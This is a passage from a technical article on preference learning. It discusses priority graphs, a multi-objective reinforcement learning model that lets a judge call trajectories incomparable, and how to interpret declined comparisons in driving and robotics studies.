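3. Each clause becomes a requirement that at least one of its attributes ranks above c. For "p or not q", these are p's "true" attribute and q's "false" attribute.

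Suitable priorities exist exactly when all the clauses can be true at once. The second step relies on the p-skyline restriction that each attribute appears only once in the formula, so this proof doesn't carry over directly to every priority graph.

When several graphs fit a person's examples, Mindolin and Chomicki look for one to which no more arrows can be added, because more arrows mean shorter lists of results. For Mary's examples, one such graph is the chain year → price → make, which eliminates the 2008 BMW even though she never called that car bad. A total order found this way results from selecting for more arrows and doesn't show that the person has complete priorities.

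### Letting the judge decline

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a judge call two trajectories incomparable. Their approach, comparison-based reinforcement learning, replaces the reward in a Markov decision process with probabilities for four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They assume the judge values each trajectory on a known number d of objectives, and the probabilities depend on the difference δ between the two value vectors.

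Drago and colleagues require "equally good" to be the most likely answer when δ is zero, and "incomparable" when there are large, equal differences in opposite directions. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for every answer. Intuitively, the loss for "incomparable" should be low at δ = (5, −5) and (−5, 5) but higher halfway between them at (0, 0), where "equally good" is more likely, and a convex function can't have this shape. Without convexity, training can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one, so their bound on the error in the learned probabilities includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

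They also propose a model that gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

- **First better:** half the sum of the entries of δ.
- **Second better:** minus that amount.
- **Equally good:** a constant α.
- **Incomparable:** β + γ√d × the standard deviation of the entries of δ.

Here are the probabilities for two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1:

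| Difference δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| (10, 1) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

In the last row, the first trajectory is better on both objectives, but the model usually predicts "incomparable" because the two margins are so different. With two objectives and β = 0, setting γ to 1/√2 fixes this problem, because "first better" then scores higher than "incomparable" exactly when both entries are positive.

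With three objectives, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model gives them identical probabilities, even though the first is Pareto dominance and the second is a conflict. Replacing each component of every value vector with twice the vector's average minus that component changes one difference into the other and leaves all the predicted answers the same. Comparisons alone therefore can't always determine which trajectories are Pareto-optimal. Drago and colleagues analyse how this kind of ambiguity depends on d and how it affects the policies an agent learns.

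The framework has no arrows between objectives. If there are finitely many outcomes, it could still represent the diamond's ranking with two objectives, each giving an outcome's position under one of the diamond's two chains. But these objectives would mix safety, risk, lane keeping and progress, and someone would still have to work out the priorities among those four.

### What a declined comparison means

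Researchers often discard the answers that would reveal gaps in the ordering. *HumanTracker* (2026) let experts call two humanoid robot movements "similar" or say that they couldn't compare them, but it left the second kind of answer out of its reward model's training. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed pairs of driving trajectories from its evaluation set when neither was clearly preferred.

A judge who declines to rank two options may find them incomparable, consider them equally good, or not know enough to decide. Drago and colleagues give the first two separate labels and set the third aside, but in practice a judge may decline for lack of information. The videos in the study by Helou and colleagues, for example, didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Follow-up questions could help to separate the three cases:

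| Follow-up | Equally good | Incomparable | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one option slightly | Chooses the improved option | May still decline | May still decline |
| Provide a clearer view or more time | Still declines | Still declines | May now be able to answer |
| Compare both options with a third | Same answer for both | Answers may differ | May decline again |

The improvement must be large enough for the judge to prefer the improved option to the original. Otherwise, a judge who tolerates small differences may keep calling the two options equal. The same person must also answer all the questions, because a gap in one person's priorities is different from a disagreement between people.

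A similar experiment could test whether a particular pair of rules should stay unranked. Viewers would compare videos in which the car leaves too little room on the left or on the right, and could decline to choose, while the researchers varied the size of each violation. If the viewers follow a total order, they will always protect the same side. If they leave the two rules unranked, they will decline whatever the sizes. If they trade one side against the other, their choice will switch at some point as the sizes change. The 14 viewers who accepted the car moving slightly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a very close pass seem to have been trading one violation against the other, although a single pair of videos can't show where they would switch.
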